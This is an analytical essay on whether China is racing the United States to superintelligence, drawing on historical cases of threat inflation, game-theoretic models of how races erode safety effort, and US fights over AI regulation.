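The Chinese government's most comprehensive plan for AI is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025. According to Transformer, it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its main targets concern adoption, and it calls for new AI devices and agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke connect this emphasis to Beijing's hope of moving the economy away from cheap exports. The plan is good evidence of what officials want ministries and provinces to work on now, but weaker evidence of their final aim, because a government could pursue both widespread adoption and superintelligence.

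The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." Transformer reads this as a sign that Beijing has not committed itself to any approach. The Chinese term translates literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence," so it can mean either a system that is useful for many jobs or one that matches people at most of them. The sentence is therefore weak evidence for a race, but it does show that the idea is part of national planning.

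A government in a hurry to build superintelligence would probably pool its country's scarce AI chips in one project. Transformer found no concerted move to do that in China, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a major state investment in AGI. This counts against a state-run race. But the US government hasn't pooled its country's chips either, and American companies are racing anyway, so this evidence can't rule out a race between companies in China.

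Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. In testimony to Congress in April, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Alibaba is therefore not keeping up in a race for compute. But Chan blames the gap partly on export controls and a shortage of capital, so Alibaba's lower spending doesn't show that it would choose not to race.

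Nvidia's H200 provides better evidence of Beijing's intentions because Beijing had a choice, and Chinese companies bought few. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years and wanted to build it first would probably have taken as many as it could. The reluctance makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest and worries most about depending on American suppliers. It would also make sense if Beijing wanted superintelligence but expected it to arrive only after Huawei had caught up.

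### Evidence that China might be racing

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI now looked certain and was only a step toward artificial superintelligence. The next month, NBC News reported that some Americans were starting to notice such talk. Rendall and colleagues, whose own view is that China isn't racing, cite the NBC report as a counterpoint.

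Companies can easily make such statements for commercial reasons. Wu was also selling cloud computing, and a company that promises AGI can attract investors and talented researchers. The statements are still the most important evidence on this side, because OpenAI and Anthropic began pursuing AGI as private companies, without a government plan, and DeepSeek or Alibaba could do the same as long as Beijing let them.

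Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. Chan notes that AI for robots is a major priority in the new Five-Year Plan and a key target for a $138 billion state venture fund. Most of that effort goes toward factories and consumer products. But if Zhu and Yao are right, anyone who looks only for giant data centers could miss a serious attempt at AGI.

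The Chinese army expects future wars to be "intelligentized," meaning that AI will help find targets, steer swarms of drones and speed up commanders' decisions. A 2019 defense white paper described such wars as approaching, and in 2022 the Communist Party's congress called for faster work on unmanned and intelligent weapons. This is strong evidence that China wants AI for its armed forces, and it supports the military reasons American officials give for export controls. But it provides little evidence of a race to superintelligence, because much less capable systems can do all of these jobs.

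Chinese leaders have had more reason to think about AGI in 2026. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported that most influential Chinese policy advisers did not expect AGI soon. Anthropic's Mythos later alarmed Chinese officials, and in July 2026 Xi gave his first known warning about losing control of AI. If he takes that danger seriously, he may also be starting to take seriously the power that such a system would bring.

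No public change of policy has followed so far. On a June podcast, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chan called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled," meaning that its leaders are convinced AI is important but are not fixated on AGI. Another guest, the former White House official R. David Edelman, agreed that talk of a race is too simple, but thought that American politicians mostly use the idea to justify policies they already want, whereas competition is "more baked into the dynamic in China." In October, Rendall and colleagues still found that China was not obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, although Reuters reported in 2025 that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States.

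Public evidence suggests that Chinese companies want AGI, while the government mainly wants AI used throughout the economy and the military. A secret state project remains possible, but if it needed huge amounts of compute, it would have to take chips from companies that already complain of having too few, and someone would probably notice.

### Who gains from the idea of a race

American technology executives were warning of a Chinese race long before there was much evidence of one. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI met US intelligence officials in 2017, told them about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project," and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could compete with it. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that "America Must Win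 the AI War." Scale AI had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it has grown to more than $1.5 billion, invested mostly in energy, chips and data centers. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race with China "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage. Companies also use the idea to argue against regulation.

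These interests are a reason to check the claims carefully, but they don't make them false. Some people who believed in the race had little commercial interest in promoting it. Transformer traces the Biden administration's fear of losing partly to researchers who worried about global catastrophes, and to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supported organizations working on those risks. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, so the article's criticism goes against the publication's financial interest.

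The claim that China isn't racing would also suit Beijing and Nvidia, because Congress would have less reason to tighten chip controls if Americans believed it. Ó hÉigeartaigh has also spent years promoting cooperation with China. Since both claims serve someone's interests, asking who benefits is less useful than asking how people have misjudged a rival's weapons program before and how they discovered their mistakes.

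### The missile gap

Threat inflation means presenting a foreign danger as larger than the evidence supports. It can happen without anyone lying, as it did when American officials overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Americans soon feared a "missile gap," a large Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). According to the CIA's own history of the episode, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird, 2013), the agency had few well-placed agents in the Soviet Union, and its early methods of gathering intelligence were poor.

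The State Department's Office of the Historian has published the secret estimates from those years. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, approved in February 1960, the intelligence agencies jointly predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. They revised their forecasts that August in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. A CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists the figures they then disagreed on.

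| Date of estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy | CIA or joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, for mid-1961 | 185 | about 140 | 140–200 |
| August 1960, for mid-1961 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| September 1961, for that time | about 50 | 10–25 | 10–25 |
| Later count | | | 4 |

By September 1961 American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers, to between 10 and 25. Even that was too high. According to a 1963 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site. The joint forecast of February 1960 was therefore 35 to 50 times too high. The United States had about 40 ICBMs by September 1961.

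In August 1960, US intelligence agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were producing ICBMs and couldn't positively identify any operational launch site. They therefore based their estimates partly on reasoning about Soviet strategy. Air Force intelligence argued that ICBMs could bring "decisive military superiority," so Soviet leaders would surely try to get it. Army intelligence answered that the lack of sightings was itself evidence that the Soviets had few ICBMs.

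The Air Force's argument closely resembles a common argument about China, that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage and Beijing must therefore be pursuing it. The advantage may be real, but that doesn't show that a particular government believes in it or has started to pursue it. The Air Force also stood to receive many of the missiles and bombers that the United States would build in response, and it gave the highest forecast for 1963 each time. Self-interest can't fully explain the high forecasts, because the CIA had no missiles to buy and still expected 150. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also contributed to them by claiming that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

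The comparison is less reassuring than it may seem, because Soviet leaders did want a large ICBM force. They built few of the first type because it was cumbersome and they were already working on a better one. By about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States. American analysts had been badly wrong about the timing but much closer on Soviet ambitions. China could likewise intend to race to superintelligence but be waiting for better Huawei chips.

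### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began with a more reasonable fear, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the next year Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that it could lead to extremely powerful bombs. But in June 1942 German leaders decided against a full-scale program, in part because they expected a bomb to come too late for the war. The United States went on to spend about $2 billion, roughly a thousand times what Germany spent.

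In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at about that time, because he had joined it to counter the German threat, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested its first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

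By then the United States had other reasons to continue. It was still fighting Japan, it had already spent most of the money, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. The case matters for AI because evidence that a rival isn't racing may come too late to stop a program that has acquired other purposes. American AI companies compete mainly with one another, so proof that China had no interest in superintelligence would probably not slow them much.

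### The Soviet biological weapons program

Sometimes a rival is running the program its opponents fear. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then built the largest biological weapons program in history. It employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the scale of the program became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

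Satellites settled the question of the missile gap because launch sites are easy to recognize. They were much less useful for detecting Soviet biological weapons, because a plant that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like one that grows them for vaccines. A very large AI project falls somewhere between the two, since it would be hard to hide but also hard to tell apart from a commercial data center. The lack of visible evidence for a Chinese superintelligence project is therefore a stronger sign that none exists than a similar lack was for Soviet biological weapons, but a weaker sign than it was for Soviet missiles.

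The Soviet program also grew partly out of many officials' mistaken belief that the American biological weapons program, which President Nixon had ended in 1969, continued in secret. The Soviet program created a real danger, even though the race these officials thought they were in did not exist.

### How a false belief could start a race

Chinese officials could make a similar mistake about the United States. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has called for a Manhattan-style program to acquire AGI, and as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, the title of the US government's AI Action Plan includes the words "Winning the Race." Four American companies are spending $650 billion in a year, and the government has kept one company's best model from foreigners. A Chinese analyst who reasoned as the US Air Force did in 1960 could easily conclude that Washington is running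 a national project to build superintelligence, though no such project is known to exist.

If Beijing believed this, it might gather the country's chips under one project, stop its companies from releasing their best models, and have its leading researchers work in secret. American officials would then see the signs of a race that are missing today, and could take them as proof that China had been racing all along.

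Part of this has already happened with chips. Chan describes China's drive to make its own as "Manhattan Project-like" and says that American restrictions shocked the Chinese state and made self-sufficiency a higher priority. China had this ambition before the restrictions, but they made the effort larger and more urgent.

The more valuable winning looks, the less suspicion it takes to start a race. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, racing alone has a payoff of only 2, and a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will also hold back. If progress in AI convinced a government that the payoff was 8, it would need to see more than a 33% chance.

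Talk of a race can also weaken advocates of AI safeguards, the people best placed to prevent one. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 said the Action Plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that people should stop treating AI's move into national security as inevitable. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China "isn't at all out of the game yet." He expected its leaders to recognize the importance of AGI later, and did not claim that China had already started an all-out effort. The lack of a Chinese race today therefore doesn't refute his forecast. But if the United States acts on that forecast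 by starting its own race, China may well follow, and then nobody will be able to tell whether Aschenbrenner foresaw the Chinese effort or helped to cause it.

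## What models of a race say about safety effort

Whether or not China is racing today, researchers have long tried to work out how much safety two rivals would give up if they raced. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. These models show what would have to be true for a longer lead or a friendlier rival to make a race safer, but they can't show what any real developer has done.

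### A lead divided by enmity

Most later work builds on a model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford report that appeared in a journal in 2016. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

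A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can do one of two things:

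- It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is worth almost *s* − *D*.

The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* exceeds 1. This is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

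With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. The laggard then expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it waits (0.4 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2). If the leader tried safety of 0.6, the laggard would expect 0.3 from waiting and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would cut its precautions and win. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety and still stay ahead.

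| Lead (*D*) | Risk at *e* = 1 | Risk at *e* = 0.5 | Risk at *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Supporters of chip controls can cite this result because a wider lead lowers the risk, and supporters of cooperation can cite it because less enmity also lowers the risk. Until the leader reaches complete safety, halving enmity has exactly the same effect as doubling the lead.

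One policy can change both the lead and enmity. If chip controls doubled the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at 80%. The model can't show whether real controls do this, because it treats the lead and enmity as independent. It also measures the lead in safety instead of months. A lead of 0.2 means the laggard would have to give up a fifth of complete safety to draw level, and nobody knows how many months of lead that equals.

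An enmity of 1 is probably too high for most governments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which uses a similar model, concedes that states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Lower enmity makes the race safer in the Armstrong model, because a competitor that has fallen behind takes fewer risks if it can tolerate defeat. But entering a race is also less frightening for a government that could tolerate losing. *International Security Applications* points out that such a government may be more tempted to break an agreement, particularly if it thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

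### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum. The table shows the results of their formulas for a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1.

| What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
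| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the two best are likely to be closer in capability. But extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners on safety. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Knowledge increases the risk in this example for a related reason. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would help. A team that knows only its own strength takes large risks when it is weak, but it wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's strength is public, even two very capable teams will cut corners if their capabilities are close. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and differences in capability are small.

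In the formula for public capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its gap to the second-best team, whichever country that team is in. If both teams are American companies, chip controls that lengthen their lead over China do not change the leader's safety.

Enmity complicates this, because an American company may mind losing to a Chinese rival more than to a domestic one. The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but that assumption is easy to relax. Suppose the leader is 0.05 ahead of an American competitor with enmity of 0.1, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese one with enmity of 1. Competition with the American company would limit the leader's safety to 0.5, and competition with the Chinese one would limit it to 0.3. The lower limit applies, so the risk is 70%. If controls doubled the lead over China to 0.6, the American competitor would set the limit, and the risk would stay at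 50% even if the lead over China grew further.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They add a decisiveness parameter, which sets how reliably a higher score wins. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6, and 98% when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, their result approaches *D*/*e*.

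In most cases a more decisive race is more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. Some states discover that they are far behind and stop competing, while others discover that they are close and cut corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

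The paper illustrates decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the United States was spending heavily. It later went ahead with the first test despite fears about igniting the atmosphere. This sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain much of the change by itself.

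AI could have high or low decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as frontier models largely are. Developers can also predict some of the gains from extra compute. But nobody knows what it takes to build superintelligence, which suggests low decisiveness. Beliefs about decisiveness matter as much as the facts, so a government that wrongly thought more chips would guarantee victory would have a stronger motive to cut safety.

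In their model, both countries choose less safety if the losing country's tests can also cause a disaster. Each country then benefits less from its own caution, because the other might cause a disaster anyway.

### Frustrated laggards and safer technology

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find conditions in which a longer lead can raise the risk, which it never does in the models discussed so far. In their model, states learn about a technology over time, and each decides whether to deploy it now or wait until it understands the dangers better. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not deploy a risky version unless it catches up. A hostile laggard that is fairly close may deploy one because it would probably lose by waiting. If it caught up, it could compete without taking such a large risk, so the shared danger would fall.

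Chip controls may not push China far enough behind to make it give up. If they turned a near tie into a moderate American lead, China could take more risks to catch up. An overwhelming American lead might make the race safer, at least in this model.

Stafford and colleagues also show that safer technology can fail to make a race safer. The reason is risk compensation, which means that people take more risks when each risk becomes smaller. A simple example shows how it works. Suppose a disaster costs a country 1 and losing the race costs it 0.4, and its rival's behavior does not change. The country can deploy one of two systems:

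- A cautious system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and otherwise wins half the time. Its expected cost is about 0.22.
- A powerful system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and otherwise wins 90% of the time. Its expected cost is about 0.33.

The country deploys the cautious system, which carries a 2% risk. Researchers then halve the powerful system's risk from 30% to 15%. Its expected loss falls to about 0.18, so the country switches, and the risk it faces rises from 2% to 15%. If researchers had cut the powerful system's risk to 1%, the country would still have switched, but the risk it faces would have fallen.

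Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when it makes a dangerous system just acceptable enough to use. It does not backfire when countries would deploy the powerful system anyway, as they are more likely to do when enmity is high. This result is not a reason to test less, because the country chooses the cautious system when it learns from a test that the risk is 30%.

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models another way to restrain a laggard, a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, through which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. Such a bargain can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.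 In a similar bargain over AI, the leader might offer access to chips.

### The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken

A government may face a simpler decision than how much safety to choose: whether to speed up at all. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries making that decision. The first to build AGI receives a benefit, *A*, and the other a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Speeding up by either country imposes an expected loss, *c*, on both, because it makes a catastrophe more likely.

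When the rival holds back, a country that speeds up gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of winning and loses *c*. The outcome depends on which is larger. With the illustrative values *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2 before subtracting *c*. In the tables below, each cell lists this country's payoff first and its rival's second.

If *c* is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma:

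| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| This country races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Both governments race and each gets a payoff of 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. A promise to hold back is not enough, even between governments that trust each other, because each would gain by breaking it. An agreement needs penalties larger than the gain from cheating.

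If *c* is 3, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each is tempted to leave and catch a hare alone. Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game, and it has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| This country races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

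With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to do the same. This threshold is 2/*c*, where *c* is the expected loss from a catastrophe, so it falls as *c* rises, to 40% if *c* is 5 and to 10% if *c* is 20.

In chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves both may die. Abraham and colleagues consider this game unrealistic for AGI, because in their model a second racer adds no danger. They acknowledge that a change to that assumption could change the game. Suppose *c* is 1 when one country races but 5 when both do, perhaps because two hurried projects are more likely to fail or to start a war:

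| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| This country races | 7, 3 | 1, 1 |

In a game of chicken, a country does best by racing alone, but if its rival is certain to race, it should hold back. Each country therefore wants to convince the other that it will race regardless. A public promise to win no matter what would be pointless in a prisoner's dilemma, where the rival races anyway, and harmful in a stag hunt, where it destroys trust. In chicken the promise might work, so both countries are tempted to make it, but if both make it and keep it, they get the worst outcome.

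Even a prisoner's dilemma can allow restraint if the countries face the same choice many times, because each can punish cheating in later rounds. AGI makes this harder, since its arrival ends the game. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. If AGI is unlikely in any one round, and both countries earn more in the meantime by going slowly together than by racing, the threat of retaliation can keep them from racing. As AGI gets closer, the threat weakens because there may be no later round to retaliate in. The best time to reach an agreement may therefore be before either government feels much need for one.

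### How likely leaders think a catastrophe is

The expected harm *c* is the harm of a catastrophe multiplied by how much racing raises its probability. In the RAND example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when *c* exceeds 2. If the harm from losing control of AI is 40 on the same scale, *c* exceeds 2 when leaders think racing raises the probability of losing control by more than 5 percentage points. The two games could therefore differ only in the leaders' estimate of this probability, even if the benefits of winning and the harm of a catastrophe are the same.

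*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, derives a similar threshold. It assigns a value of 0 to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, 1 to a safe victory, and −*k* to loss of control. If only one country would build it, that country does better to hold back once its chance of losing control is above 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

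The post replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that mutual restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. Ash's figure requires *k* to be below 1, meaning that losing control is less bad than winning is good. Few people who think AI could kill everyone would accept that, though one commenter noted that a leader who hoped AI would defeat aging might value victory very highly. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, which reaches the threshold if *k* is at least 9.

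The two governments may not agree on the probability. Suppose, in the RAND example, that American leaders put it at 3% and Chinese leaders at 8%. The Americans see a prisoner's dilemma and race whatever China does. The Chinese would prefer mutual restraint, but once they expect the Americans to race, racing is also their best choice, so the less worried government's estimate determines the outcome. One country's private research into loss of control would therefore achieve little unless its rival also believed the results. Joint or openly published assessments could do more, but a race makes them harder to produce.

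Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad losing control would have to be before self-interest favored a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, a country that races and wins faces a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing carries no such risk but slows a country down. They measure the harm from losing control on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. The table shows thresholds calculated from their model for a winner-take-all contest in which a small advantage matters a lot. A country pauses if it thinks the harm from losing control would be greater than the number shown.

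| | Rivals exactly level | Leader, ahead by 0.2 | Laggard, behind by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses | 1.6 | Pauses at any cost | 3.6 |
| If the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Suppose both countries put the cost at 2. If they are level, they face a stag hunt, in which each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races otherwise. If one is ahead by 0.2, it pauses whatever the other does, but the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. The laggard then wins about 38% of the time, so the risk of catastrophe is about 6%.

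If the two rivals are level, the risk is zero when both pause and 15% when both race. A lead for one country guards against the 15% risk, but it also makes zero risk unattainable unless leaders fear losing control more. If both put the cost of losing control at 4, the country behind would pause too. In this example, being level is safer only if the two countries have at least a 62% chance of agreeing to pause.

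Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more likely because fear of losing control is growing. They cite opinion polls, open letters, safety summits and new government institutes. Much of this evidence comes from Western scientists and the American public, and it gives little indication of what leaders in Washington or Beijing would risk. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The group's thresholds don't depend on whether a moratorium is becoming more likely. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that adding catastrophic risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

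### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume a country has one set of preferences. But American companies decide how much to test, and their government only partly influences them. A president may care most about the next election, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, and a company's chief executive may care most about the next quarter. Even if two governments in a stag hunt agreed to hold back, they might still have to restrain companies that are in a prisoner's dilemma with one another.

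The models also assume that players know the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same information and view of the risks, and list both assumptions as limitations. Real leaders don't know whether AGI would bring a decisive advantage or how likely they are to lose control of it. Nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or the harm from a catastrophe for the United States and China, so the percentages in this section describe the models' behavior and are not forecasts. Wargames and experiments can at least test whether people under pressure choose as the models predict.

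In nearly all of these models, every precaution slows a team down and gives it no advantage. That is true of some precautions, such as waiting three months before using a new AI model. But a test can also catch a fault that would have ruined a training run or driven customers away. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that checking AI's work is becoming a source of competitive advantage, because businesses will pay for results they can trust. They also expect companies to deploy unchecked systems when checking costs too much and others bear the harm. If they are right on both points, competition would encourage tests for faults that customers notice and discourage tests for rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

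For AI safety, time can matter as much as money. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that neither controls. Danger begins when the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, and grows as the gap widens. A company in this model can't make its AI safer by hiring more testers. It can only slow down until safety knowledge catches up. Real developers can make AI somewhat safer either way, so a race might make AI more dangerous even if it didn't reduce their testing budgets.

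## Has fear of China displaced risk assessment in practice?

Game theory can explain why a fearful competitor might test less, but evidence that this has happened has to come from real decisions. The clearest evidence would be a case in which someone cancelled, narrowed or delayed a risk assessment and gave China as the reason. Even then, the stated reason might not be the real one, because a company that objects to the cost of testing may cite China to persuade policymakers in Washington. The circumstances of a decision can help show whether the stated reason is the real one. Fear of China explains less if a politician had promised, before a Chinese breakthrough, to repeal a rule, or if a company rushed a test to beat a domestic competitor.

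### Rules defeated or repealed

California came close to requiring risk assessments in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks before release, keep the ability to shut them down, and hire outside auditors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI," according to Transformer.

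The China argument was part of the campaign against SB 1047, but there is little sign that it decided the outcome. Governor Gavin Newsom's explanation for vetoing the bill did not rest on China; he objected that it singled out large, expensive models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed the bill, and they had a commercial reason to, because it would have let the state sue them. A year later Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments and to report serious incidents, but does not require outside audits.

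The repeal of President Biden's AI order in January 2025 is a stronger case because it cancelled an existing duty to report safety tests to the government, though developers could still run them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the White House's complaint that the order's "onerous" requirements threatened American technological leadership. David Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 in defense of the repeal, but R1 came out the same day, so it can't have been the cause. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in July 2024, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Fear of losing the lead may have contributed, but so did a general dislike of regulation and of Biden's policies.

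Opponents of state AI laws relied on the China argument even more heavily. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI in a large budget bill. Lawfare quotes a technology trade group's head, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China," and advertisements that said "we can't let China get the upper hand." The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Trump later warned that China would easily catch up if American companies faced 50 different sets of rules. A few weeks after that, in December, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

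Blocking SB 53 would affect tests for catastrophic risks because it makes developers disclose how they assess such risks, but many other state AI laws concern unrelated matters such as fake videos or hiring discrimination. The Senate vote also shows that the China argument can fail badly even when both parties in Congress want to stay ahead of China. Its supporters have kept trying, and in August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. Transformer reports that the fund opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

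Trump objected to the 2026 calls for slower AI development on the grounds that constraints would only benefit China, which is the kind of reasoning we would expect if fear of China had displaced risk assessment. Sacks responded with a different objection, which does not depend on competition with China. According to Axios, he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors.

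### How the idea of a race can block rules

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, sees a common pattern in such decisions, the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice." A government that believes this delays regulation until it has an unbeatable lead. Since its rival reasons the same way, both end up with fewer safeguards.

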